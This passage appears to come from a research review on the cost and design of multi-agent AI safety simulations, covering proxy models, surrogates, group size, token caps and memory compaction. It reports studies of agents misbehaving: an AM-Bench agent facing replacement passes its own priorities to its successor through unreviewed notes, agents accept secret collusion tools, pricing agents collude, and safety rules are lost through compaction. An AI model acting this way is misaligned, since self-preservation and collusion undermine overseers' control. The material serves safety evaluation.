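Ye and colleagues agree that no single study can test everything, but argue that stronger claims need more extensive audits. An exploratory study should show that its result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model, while a study that recommends a policy needs much broader checks. They advise researchers to first test the choices most likely to affect the claimed mechanism, and to list what they left untested so that other groups can fill the gaps.

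This is sensible, but it relies on researchers guessing correctly which choices matter. Ye and colleagues write that nobody can tell which do without an audit, and their findings about feed size and activity changed within five months. A small laboratory could instead change many minor details at random and run each resulting version once. It would learn how much the result varies, though not which detail caused a difference.

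Listing the untested choices takes almost no work, provided the paper describes the tested setup well enough for others to build on it. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations and found that none fully specified its main model call. On a scale from 0 to 2, descriptions of that call averaged 1.00 in papers that explained a mechanism and 0.72 in papers that drew conclusions about policy. Ye and colleagues recommend the opposite, with fuller descriptions in the policy papers. One person did all the scoring, and with so few papers the difference could be due to chance.

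## Can cheaper models stand in for expensive ones?

A cheaper model can help researchers find scenarios worth testing, but its failure rate is a poor estimate of an expensive model's, and it can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Researchers may still want to use one because a CIVA run that costs about $20 on Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $0.50 on GPT-6 Luna. A proxy model is a cheaper language model used in place of the target, which is the model a claim is about.

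Cost often influences the choice of model, as it did in Emergence World. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a common measure of its size), partly to keep 19,200 two-player games manageable. The choice also had scientific benefits, because researchers can download these models and read off the probability of each action. Small models are a sound choice for drawing conclusions about small models, but conclusions about larger ones need further evidence.

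### What each use requires

A proxy works for finding risky scenarios if it fails in most of the scenarios where the target would fail. False alarms matter less, because researchers can rerun each suspicious scenario on the target. Suppose running 1,000 scenarios once each costs $20,000 on the target and $500 on the proxy. If the proxy fails in 100 of them, rerunning those on the target costs another $2,000, for a total of $2,500.

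The group still doesn't know what the proxy missed. It could check by spending $1,000 to run the target on 50 of the other 900 scenarios, chosen at random. If the target failed in none of those runs, it could still fail in up to about 6% of the 900, or roughly 50 scenarios, if each were run once.

When a proxy is used to compare conditions, it must respond to a change in the same direction as the target, but its failure rates can differ. Suppose a new market rule lowers collusion from 60% to 40% of runs with the proxy and from 30% to 20% with the target. The proxy's results correctly show that the rule reduces collusion, although they overstate the target's collusion rate in both conditions.

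A cheaper model's failure rate is an accurate estimate of the target's only if the two rates match, and researchers can't know whether they match without running the target. But they can measure the gap on a sample of target runs and correct the estimate.

### Do large and small models behave alike?

Large models sometimes score similarly. *SocioVerse2* (2026) tested how well agents running on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B reproduced a set of rule-based social simulations, and the three models' average scores were within 0.015 of one another. But capable models can also differ sharply, as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 did when Ye and colleagues changed the layout of a persona.

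In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) compared twelve smaller models, including four sizes of Qwen3, in the same multi-agent games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents played for ten rounds. In a public-goods game, four agents chose how much of their money to put into a shared pool. In a naming game, 24 agents tried to settle on a common name, and Bin Tareaf then measured how large a stubborn minority had to be to overturn it.

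| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Share of money contributed in the last round | Runs that agreed on a name | Minority needed to overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 14 billion | 85% | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| 32 billion | 95% | 0% | 100% | 20% |

The smallest model would have been a good proxy for whether the agents agree on a name but a very bad one for whether they cooperate. A trend in one family of models also may not hold in another. Last-round contributions fell with size in Qwen3 but rose from 48% to 79% between the 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Bin Tareaf compared agents with people rather than testing safety, but many safety simulations study the same kinds of behaviour.

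The differences can be just as large in a test of collusion. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in four-player games a private message channel or private strategic hints to share with one partner. They told the agents that the tool was unfair to the other players. Qwen2.5-7B accepted all 500 offers of each tool, while Qwen2.5-72B refused all 100. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B both accepted every offer.

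Small models also hid the effects of changing the setup. When Zeng and Rudzicz left out the language about unfairness, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%. The 7-billion-parameter version already accepted everything, so it could not have shown that softer wording increases acceptance. Removing the instruction to maximise points cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints from 100% to 14% but changed nothing in the eight open-weight models. The paper's evidence about what agents do after agreeing to collude comes only from full games played by models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

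A proxy can also miss failures that require more ability. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to draw on a shared resource, such as electricity, that overloads if too many do so at once. Larger models caused an overload 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%. Agents choosing at random, at a rate matched to the capacity, would have caused one about 26% to 31% of the time. Mori and Johnson suggest that agents which reason alike from the same history tend to make the same choice. They caution that the comparison did not hold everything else constant. The smaller group also included some much older models, so size may not explain the gap.

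The evidence for a size threshold is better in single models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 13 models to write insecure code and measured how much this damaged their behaviour on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The damage was close to zero in the smallest models and increased with size (correlation 0.67), mainly because of models above 200 billion parameters. A company that checked its training data on a 4-billion-parameter model could easily have missed the problem.

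Size only partly explains the differences in safety between models. *aiXamine* (2026), a suite of single-model safety tests, attributes most of them to post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds, although very small models may not learn safe behaviour well. A smaller model from the same family, with similar post-training, is therefore a sensible first choice of proxy, but the Qwen results show that it still needs checking against the target model.

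### Similar failure rates, different failures

A small model and a larger one may take the same harmful action for different reasons, the small one because it misunderstood the situation and the larger one as part of a plan. A small model can also seem well behaved for the wrong reason. In a bargaining game, Bin Tareaf's Qwen3-8B agents accepted every offer, including offers of 10 points when refusing would have earned them 40. They looked generous, but probably only because they were not responding to the payoffs at all.

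Interaction between agents seems to make this problem worse. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tried to replicate nine laboratory experiments on human decisions. Qwen-72B reproduced seven, while Qwen-7B failed on six. Across the models, experiments with several interacting agents were harder to reproduce than those with a single decision-maker.

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at how often single agents misbehave and whether they seem to know it. Each agent was given routine tasks in 35 simulated workplaces. As it works, the agent discovers a threat, such as its own replacement, and an opportunity to respond improperly. In one scenario, any notes the agent leaves in shared storage will become part of its successor's instructions without review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the notes to pass on its own priorities.

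Each model gave 25 responses per scenario. The table shows how often each model misbehaved, and how often it did so after the researchers removed the threat or the opportunity.

| Model | Threat and opportunity | Opportunity only | Threat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 8.9% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 18.1% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5% | 20.2% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.5% | 34.9% |
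| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 35.1% | 14.1% |

When both the threat and the opportunity were present, the misbehavior rates of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini differed by less than two points. But removing the threat made GPT-5.4 misbehave less and mini misbehave more, so someone who tested only mini would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the threat affects GPT-5.4. Flash was a good proxy for Pro when only the opportunity remained (35.1% and 34.5%) but a poor one when only the threat remained (14.1% and 34.9%).

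A judge model also read each agent's written reasoning to check whether the agent noticed the threat, noticed the opportunity, recognised that taking it would be wrong, and gave a reason for its choice. Among cases of misbehaviour, the reasoning met all four conditions 61% of the time for Pro and 18% for Flash, so Pro seemed to misbehave knowingly more often than Flash did. A safeguard that scans an agent's reasoning for admitted wrongdoing could therefore look much weaker in tests on Flash than it would be on Pro. However, written reasoning can be misleading, and the judge agreed with a human expert less closely about reasoning than about misbehaviour.

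Repeating a scenario can also help show whether a failure is strategic or accidental, because an agent that takes the same harmful action every time is more likely to be pursuing a goal than one whose errors vary. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error came from this variation. They found no general rule that larger models fail more consistently, and in several settings they were less consistent. Researchers therefore can't tell from a model's size alone whether its failures are strategic or accidental.

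It may be safer to use cheaper models for only some of the agents. In the pricing experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a matched pair of agents raised prices to 22% above the competitive level, and a pair with 32 and 14 billion parameters raised them to 21% above it. In the mixed pair, the larger model led and the smaller one followed, but they took much longer than the matched pair to settle on a price. This suggests that a cheaper partner may be adequate for studying what the larger agent will do, but it doesn't show that two small agents would collude as strongly.

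### Correcting an expensive estimate with cheap runs

Running a cheaper model can improve an estimate of an expensive model's failure rate, even if the two models fail at different rates. Suppose researchers run the cheaper model on 500 scenarios and the expensive model on a random 50 of them. Both models fail in 30% of those 50, but the cheaper model fails in 40% of all 500. The 50 were probably easier than average, so the expensive model's true rate is probably above 30%. If the two models' outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, researchers can correct the estimate by adding 0.8 times the ten-point difference between the cheaper model's two rates, which gives 38%.

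Statisticians call this method a control variate. With *n* expensive runs and *N* cheap ones, where the *N* scenarios include the *n*, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

variance = (*s*²/*n*)[1 − *r*²(1 − *n*/*N*)]

Here *s*² is the run-to-run variance of the target's outcome, and *r* is the correlation between the two models' outcomes on the same scenarios. The first factor is the variance without any cheap runs, and the bracket is the fraction of it that remains when they are added.

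| Correlation | Variance remaining | Expensive runs that 50 are worth | Cost of that many expensive runs | Cost with 500 cheap runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42% | 118 | $2,360 | $1,250 |
| 0.3 | 92% | 54 | $1,090 | $1,250 |

If a run costs $20 on the target model and $0.50 on the cheap one, the cheap runs save about $1,100 in the first case and waste about $160 in the second. This design breaks even at a correlation of 0.47. The best possible mix of cheap and expensive runs lowers the break-even point to about 0.31, below which running only the target costs less.

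A high correlation is hard to reach in simulations with a yes-or-no outcome, because chance affects each run separately even when the scenario is the same. In the previous section's example, the variance was 0.04 between versions of a setup and 0.16 between runs of the same version. Even if the proxy had exactly the target's failure rate in every version, the correlation between single runs would be only 0.04/0.20, or 0.2. Averaging many cheap runs of each version could raise it to at most 0.45, but at these prices the extra runs would cost more than they saved.

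The method works better when the scenario largely decides the outcome, as it does in some AM-Bench scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 96% of responses to one legal scenario and 4% to another. Graded outcomes, such as an average price, may also correlate more strongly than yes-or-no ones.

Researchers have to measure the correlation between the cheaper model and the target they are testing. Llama's small and large versions agreed about the unfair tools while Qwen's disagreed completely, so the correlation for one pair of models is a poor guide to another pair. Using the wrong correlation doesn't bias the estimate if the 50 scenarios are a random sample, but it can make the result less precise than no correction at all. Fifty matched runs measure the correlation only roughly, since an observed value of 0.3 has a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.53. The correlation is even harder to measure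 when failures are rare. If the target fails in 1% of runs, 50 runs will contain no failures about 60% of the time, and the correlation then can't be calculated.

Existing work applies the idea to single models, usually to save on human or expert labels. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) uses it to compare two models' answers, and *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) applies it to mathematics. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) states that these signals reduce variance but do not replace the trusted labels. The same should hold in simulations, where cheap runs supplement the target model's runs.

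### Replacing agents with fitted rules

A surrogate replaces the language model with a simple statistical rule fitted to the model's choices. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) proposes surrogates for questions about a whole population, such as whether an opinion spreads. Its main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which each household decides every month whether to work and how much to spend.

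Itkin first classifies what the agents perceive and remember, to predict how the surrogate's error will change with population size. Itkin then checks whether the outcome depends on the agents' decisions at all. EconAgent had reported a strong negative correlation (−0.92) between unemployment and economic output, a pattern known as Okun's law. When Itkin chose at random which households worked, the correlation was even stronger (−0.998). The number of workers almost completely determines output in this simulation, so the pattern is not evidence of how language models behave. The same check would be useful in safety work, because a harm that also occurs with random agents may come from the rules of the simulation.

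To build the surrogate, Itkin gives a language model the simulation's prompts under many circumstances and records its decisions. For EconAgent, 3,000 decisions from DeepSeek cost $0.44 and 6,000 cost $0.67. Itkin then fits two equations with twelve parameters in total, one for the chance that a household works and one for how much it spends. After that, a laptop can simulate any number of households without calling the language model.

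The last step compares the result with a published figure not used in the fitting, the correlation of −0.62 between unemployment and inflation in EconAgent. When Itkin asked DeepSeek to reason before each decision, the surrogate gave −0.73 with plain wording and −0.66 with wording that emphasised inflation. Without reasoning, it gave −0.43 and +0.04 respectively. Related models gave −0.78 and −0.84. A surrogate's results therefore depend on the particular model and prompt it was fitted to, and fitting it to a cheap model's decisions does not make it a surrogate for an expensive one.

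### Predicting the surrogate's error

The simplest surrogate treats every agent as an average agent. If all agents see the same figure, such as the inflation rate, their individual differences average out as the population grows, and quadrupling the population halves the error. If agents see only what circulates in their own community, adding more communities reduces the error, but adding more agents to each community does not remove it. If agents respond to their immediate neighbours, the error depends on who is connected to whom and can grow with the population. Agents that act on their history need a rule that includes memory. In Itkin's tests, DeepSeek's past interactions influenced its opinions, but the effect faded after a few steps.

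Itkin tested five predictions about each of the two household decisions. All five held for spending, but two failed for the decision to work. When each household misread the price signal in its own way, the error should have shrunk as the population grew, but it stayed at 0.018. When households in the same community shared a misreading, going from 5 to 80 communities should have cut the error to a quarter, but it fell by only about half.

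Itkin traced both failures to the shape of the response. Suppose 0% of households work when they read the signal as 0, 90% when they read it as 1, and 100% when they read it as 2. If half read 0 and half read 2, then 50% work. A surrogate that gives everyone the average signal of 1 predicts 90%, and adding more households does not help. If misreadings shift a household's response by *m* on average, with variance *v*, the error stops improving at a population of around

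*N** = *v*/*m*²

This comes to about 29 households for working and 25,000 for spending. Itkin found the explanation after seeing the results, but it matches the size of both failures without further fitting. The main predictions also held for 12 of 13 sets of decisions from models by five companies. The exception was GPT-4o mini, the smallest model tested.

Itkin applied the method to seven other simulations as well.

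| Simulation | What the surrogate reproduced |
|---|---|
| OASIS (social media) | Accurate when everyone sees the same ranking of posts; needs a separate rule for each community when feeds differ |
| AgentSociety (city life) | No polarisation with one average rule; polarisation returns when the model tracks pairs of agents and their memories |
| Generative Agents (town) | News of a party reaches 11.4 of 25 residents on average, compared with 13 in the original |
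| AgentTorch (COVID-19 in New York) | Accurate for decisions to isolate; overestimates peak infections if everyone mixes at random |
| A consensus game | The published pattern of following the majority |
| An epidemic with voluntary isolation | The published flattening of the epidemic and its repeated waves |
| LLMTraveler (commuting) | Travel times within 4.7% of the theoretical equilibrium; most models in the original were within 10% |

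These tests are encouraging but fairly loose. The party result depends on how many acquaintances each resident has, and plausible assumptions about that number give results from 7 to 19 residents. Itkin acknowledges that no test ran a simulation with its original model and reproduced its published number. Itkin wrote down predictions in advance but saved them to the project's records together with the results, so outsiders can't confirm that the predictions came first.

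An eighth attempt failed to reproduce extreme events, a failure that matters for safety. In TwinMarket, a simulated stock market, the original agents occasionally produced extreme price swings. Itkin's fitted traders followed trends and copied one another, as expected, but the swings appeared only after Itkin raised the assumed effect of each trade on the price. The decisions collected from individual agents were not enough to predict a crash.

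### Archetypes and stored plans

AgentTorch simulates millions of people by grouping them into archetypes, such as people of the same age and occupation. It queries the language model once for each archetype and uses the answer for everyone in that group. With 100 archetypes, simulating one million people takes 100 queries per step instead of one million.

Querying a model once per archetype and applying the answer to every agent of that type can badly distort rare behaviour. Suppose each agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing something harmful at a given step. With a million separate agents, about 1,000 would do it. With 100 equal archetypes, there is a 90% chance that no agent does it, and otherwise at least 10,000 do it at once. The expected number is still 1,000, but neither outcome is close to that. Using the model's probabilities instead of a single answer would avoid this, but estimating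 a probability of 0.1% takes thousands of queries.

An older method keeps the language model but reuses its earlier output when an agent repeats an activity. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied it to the Generative Agents town in *Affordable Generative Agents*, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first time an agent plans an activity, the model breaks it down into actions, and the software stores them along with the objects they require. When the agent later writes a plan whose description has a similarity score of at least 0.97 out of 1 with the stored one, the software checks that the objects are still available and repeats the stored actions.

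Yu and colleagues also shortened the agents' memories. In the original town, each conversation added about 2,000 tokens of past events to the prompt. Yu and colleagues replaced these with a summary of about 100 tokens and a short description of the relationship, such as "acquaintances" and "friendly". Together, the two changes cut the total for 25 agents by 57%, from 25.41 million tokens to 10.86 million.

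Stored plans suit routines such as brushing one's teeth. They are riskier when an agent's motives can change, because the software checks the objects in the room but not what has happened between the agents. A resident who was robbed yesterday may go to the café today for a different reason, but if the plan is worded the same, the software replays the old visit. The language model still writes the overall plan, so the simulation would show an openly new plan but miss a familiar one carried out in a new and harmful way.

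### What the averages leave out

These methods remove what safety researchers often look for. A surrogate chooses from a fixed list of actions, so it can't invent a new form of fraud. If one decision in 1,000 is harmful, a set of 3,000 decisions will contain about three examples, and a twelve-parameter rule will probably treat them as noise. Averages also hide differences between agents that run on the same model. Of the three Gemini agents in Emergence World's mixed town, two committed nearly all of the group's violations, but a surrogate based on the group's average would give each agent 73.

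Surrogates are more suitable when the harm comes from many ordinary decisions adding up, such as an overloaded power grid or a general rise in prices. They could also make up the crowd while the full target model runs the few agents under study. In a society of 1,000 with ten full agents, this would cut calls to the target model by 99%. The ten could still surprise the researchers, but the simulation would miss any harmful idea that would have started in the crowd.

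## What is lost when runs are made smaller, shorter or capped?

Cutting down a simulation can hide a failure that would occur at full size, or create one that would not. In one study, pricing agents colluded in pairs but not in groups of five. In another, agents shared a resource well in groups of four but ran it down in groups of 64. Researchers therefore can't assume that the full version would be worse than the small one.

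Cutting the number of agents or turns is tempting because input tokens in a shared conversation grow roughly with the square of each. The table shows different cuts to the earlier ten-agent example on Claude Opus 5.5. In the fourth row, the software stops each agent once it has used a set number of tokens, called its token budget.

| Version | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
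|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, 100 turns | 101 million | $408 | $34 |
| 5 agents, 100 turns | 26 million | $105 | $10 |
| 10 agents, 50 turns | 26 million | $104 | $12 |
| 10 agents, at most 5 million tokens each | 50 million | $202 | $19 |
| 5 agents, 50 turns | 7 million | $28 | $3.55 |

The cap halves the cost but still leaves 70 of the 100 turns, because the last turns are the most expensive.

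### Fewer agents

The pricing result comes from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, which ran markets of two to five identical sellers ten times each, for up to 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level | Average rounds until collusion was stable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 36% | 208 |
| 4 | 11% | 542 |
| 5 | 3% | Not within 1,000 |

A researcher who used two agents to represent a market of five firms would report collusion that the five-agent version did not produce.

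Shared resources can show the opposite pattern. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three models write strategies for simple games and turn them into code. The code then played without further calls to the model, which made groups of up to 256 practical. In one game, players choose whether to harvest a regrowing stock gently or intensively. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies did well in groups of four, even when the prompts asked for selfish ones. In groups of 64, they reached only half of the possible welfare, even when every prompt asked for strategies that benefit the group. With those same group-minded prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well at every size, so the effect of group size depended on the model.

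Willis and colleagues also let a population of 512 users copy the models and attitudes that earned the most. The harvesting game settled at 91% of the range between the worst and best possible outcomes with groups of four, but at only 15% with groups of 64. This is probably because some small groups happen to consist entirely of cooperators and prosper, so others copy them.

A large group is also more likely to contain at least one destructive member. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of ruining a resource for everyone, a group of five loses it 5% of the time and a group of 100 loses it 63% of the time.

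Changing the number of agents can also change the setting. *Theory of Scene* (2026) increased the population of GovSim, a resource-sharing simulation, from 5 to 100 agents while keeping the shared pool at 100 units. Cooperation had nearly collapsed by 50 agents under every existing method of running them. But five agents have 20 units each and 50 have two, so the smaller version also has ten times the resources per agent. Anyone who shrinks a simulation has to decide whether to keep total resources or resources per agent constant.

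The number of agents a simulation needs varies widely. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied groups that settle on one of two words through meetings in pairs. They simulated large groups by storing each model's probabilities instead of calling the model every time. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and the group preference reversed only with six or more agents. In some cases two agents were enough to make the outcome certain, while in others chance still mattered at around 10,000. Results varied more between runs in small groups because early luck often decided them, so part of the money saved by using fewer agents has to be spent on extra runs with different seeds.

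Adding agents may matter less once a group reaches a certain size. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly as groups got larger. Its main results, from groups of 50, may therefore slightly understate the problem in larger groups.

### How cost set the size of Eco3S

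Papers rarely explain how they chose the size of a simulation, but Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2026) do so in *Eco3S*, a framework for simulating economies. In its main scenario, residents, officials and rebels respond to the decline of China's Grand Canal under the Qing dynasty. Wei and colleagues tried populations from 100 to 10,000 and chose 2,000 for their two historical scenarios, to balance stable overall results against computing costs and the price of calls to hosted models.

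The researchers tried horizons of 3 to 20 steps, and chose 15 for the canal scenario, 10 for one about the origins of government and 3 for one about news spreading in an Indian village. Cost was one of three general criteria for these settings, alongside stable trends and varied individual behaviour. They also chose 3 steps for the village scenario because the field experiment it imitates measured outcomes after three days.

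Wei and colleagues also saved time in the historical scenarios by giving each agent a 5% chance of responding at a given step, so about 100 of the 2,000 agents did. They say that higher probabilities made runs take much longer without materially changing the main trends.

Runs of 10,000 agents fluctuated less and ended earlier than runs of 200, with a sharp change in the rebellion in 1657, when the canal closed and people moved away. According to the main text, the framework scales "without behavioral degradation", but the appendix describes qualitative and quantitative differences between the two sizes. The comparison leaves out the 2,000 agents used for the main results. Checking that size would have taken time as well as money, because five steps took 16 minutes with 2,000 agents and 83 minutes with 10,000.

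### A shorter horizon

Short runs can miss failures that take time to develop. In the pricing study, a limit of 300 rounds would have hidden most of the collusion among four sellers, who took 542 rounds on average to collude. Five sellers might also have colluded in a longer run, so the finding that they compete applies only to the first 1,000 rounds. In Emergence World, every GPT-5-mini agent died within seven days, which a two-day run could have missed.

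*OpenART* (2026) examined 10,000 single-agent cases in which the agent read something in its environment that later led it to act unsafely. The unsafe action came a median of 37 actions later, and the middle half of the delays ran from 20 to 66 actions. A test that stopped 20 actions after the agent read the material would have missed about three-quarters of these failures. The sample may also leave out longer delays, since it contains only failures that appeared before the test ended.

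A short run can also make a temporary state look lasting. CIVA communities that rejected tradition boomed before levelling off, so a short run would have shown only the boom. If agents know when the run will end, shortening it can change their behaviour from the start. GPT-5.2 was far more violent in Payne's games with deadlines than in those without, although the scenarios also differed in other ways.

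Researchers sometimes shorten runs to pay for more agents, which makes the effect of group size hard to identify. For example, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) ran groups of three and five agents for 200 rounds, but groups of ten for only 30, twice per model, because of the cost. Any difference between groups of five and ten after round 30 is therefore unknown.

### Agentopia on one graphics card

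*Agentopia* (2026) simulated the lives of 100 agents over ten years. In *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (August 2026), Luo tried to find out how much of this could run on a single consumer graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. Luo's port used five agents in one apartment building, aimed to simulate one year, and replaced the original 397-billion-parameter model with a compressed one of 8 billion parameters.

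The port simulates five agents for one year, or 260 agent-weeks, compared with 52,000 in the original. A full run took 33 to 40 hours. If run time grew in proportion to agent-weeks, simulating the original's population and time span on the same card would take nine to eleven months, even with the small model.

Two of the three runs reached week 52. The third stopped in week 51 because the prompt reached the 24,576-token limit. In 10.2% of the 13,084 activity records, at least one field contained no response. Many of the other records were repetitive, and between 14% and 18% of the agents' descriptions of solo activities exactly duplicated earlier ones.

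No agent died or triggered a health warning. Luo does not credit the health system for this, since both attempts to run the simulation without it broke down, at weeks 21 and 38. Luo also declines to claim that the port's memory system made the agents behave differently, that five agents represent a population, or that the study reproduces the original at the same scale. The port shows that such a simulation can run for about a year on cheap hardware.

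The missing responses would be a serious problem for a safety study, because an agent that fails to answer does nothing, which can look like restraint. The port also changed the population, horizon, model and memory together, so a difference from the original could not be traced to any one of them.

### A cap on tokens

The best evidence about token budgets comes from single agents working on tasks with right answers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The study raised the budgets, let the models submit repeated answers, and summarised earlier text when it grew too long. The table shows the average gain over the typical published budget on five of the benchmarks.

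| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
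| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains also depend on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The table shows almost no gain on these benchmarks because their typical budgets can already be large.

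The other two benchmarks covered hacking, with budgets of up to 50 million and 100 million tokens. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model could complete a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. For shorter hacking tasks, AISI estimated the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

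Newer models usually gained more from large budgets, so a fixed cap can understate both a model's ability and the progress from one model to the next. But raising the cap is expensive. On Claude Opus 5.5, 2.5 million input tokens cost $10 at the ordinary price or $0.50 as cache reads, while 50 million cost $200 or $10.

### From task scores to group behaviour

These results matter for multi-agent safety tests when a failure takes skill. If agents need many steps to break into a system or hide a fraud, a test with a tight token cap may miss these failures because the agents run out of tokens first.

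The results don't show that agents with larger budgets behave worse. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved from the first correct answer onwards, so their curves could never fall. Cooperation can rise or fall, because an agent with more tokens might find a way to cheat or might notice that cheating will start a feud.

Splitting a budget into many short attempts doesn't always work as well as using it for one long attempt. In a study of three benchmarks where each step builds on earlier ones, ten short attempts beat one long attempt only when the total budget was close to the largest tested. Simulations also build on their own history, so many truncated runs may be a poor replacement for a few long ones, though the study did not test groups.

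When agents run in a group, a cap on one also affects the others. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a six-day exercise in which ten agents trained AI models. Grok 4.7 ran out of credit for model calls at hour 102. In a simulated market, running out of credit in this way would remove a competitor for reasons unrelated to the market. Researchers should therefore record whether each agent finished, stopped by choice or hit its cap.

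Whether agents know their budget also matters. *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test of single agents over several simulated weeks, shows the agent its remaining budget each simulated day. This lets the agent pace itself, but also makes saving money part of the task.

A plot of the failure rate against spending per run shows whether a cap matters. If the curve flattens well before the cap, a larger budget would probably not change the rate much. If the curve is still changing at the cap, the result applies only to that budget. Researchers can plot the whole curve from one set of long runs by checking which runs had failed by each level of spending. This works only if the agents aren't told when they will be stopped, since an agent told that it has a small budget may plan differently from the start.

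### Memory compression

Many systems save tokens by replacing older text with a summary, a step called compaction. Anything the summary leaves out can no longer influence the agent.

Safety rules are especially easy to lose. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compress text while keeping the safety rules. 53% of the rules survived one round of compression, and 10% survived five. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction in real work sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) suggests that this happens because summaries are written to help with the task, and a rule that never comes up until someone breaks it doesn't help with the task.

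Long texts can weaken a model's attention to rules even without compaction. *Governance Decay* (2026) separates the two effects by testing the same situation with the rule present, compacted, absent, or pinned (kept outside the summary by the software). It attributes the loss to the summary deleting the rule, not just to the length of the text.

Pinning 500 tokens of rules by resending them to ten agents on each of 100 turns adds 500,000 input tokens, which costs only $2 on Opus 5.5 without caching. Many simulations already resend the role and rules every turn, so the information at risk is what the agents agreed or did to one another during the run.

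Compacting an agent's memory can create failures or hide them. An agent may break a promise it has forgotten and look treacherous. If it forgets a theft, it has no reason to retaliate, so a feud like the one between Kade and Flora in Emergence World might never begin. If the deployed system also compacts its memory, the simulation should do so the same way. Otherwise, researchers should treat compaction as a separate condition.

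### Repeating a few runs at full size

The most direct way to check whether smaller runs change the conclusion is to repeat a few at the size the claim is about. With caching, 100 runs with five agents and 50 turns cost about $355, and ten runs with ten agents and 100 turns cost about $340.

Ten full runs can expose a large error. If agents collude in 80% of the small runs but in none of the ten full ones, chance is not a plausible explanation. If none of the 100 small runs fails, the failure rate at that size is probably below 3%. One failure in the ten full runs would then be weak evidence of a difference. Two or more would be stronger evidence, because a 3% failure rate would produce that many only about 3% of the time.

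Agreement between small and full runs is less informative when failures are rare, because ten full runs without a failure are too few to confirm the 3% bound from the small runs. Evaluators who want to claim that failures are rare at full size need to do most of their runs at that size.

If the results differ, researchers can undo one cut at a time. In this example, a run with all ten agents but only 50 turns costs $12, and a run with five agents and all 100 turns costs $10. Ten runs of each would cost about $220 and could show whether cutting agents or cutting turns changed the result, if the effect is large.

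## Who can afford these evaluations, and will falling prices change that?

A university group can pay for a modest multi-agent safety study, since the whole CIVA study cost less than $4,000. Repeated tests of many leading models can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is more than most universities can pay but trivial for a large AI developer. Falling prices help most with simulations that any capable model can run. They help much less with tests of the newest models, and companies decide whether to release those models before prices fall.

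### The bill for a large set of agent tests

The best public cost figures come from tests of single agents. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents built on nine models through nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts (single attempts at a task) cost about $40,000, an average of about $1.84 each. These are mostly capability tests in which an agent works alone, so the total shows the cost of broad testing but not of simulating a society.

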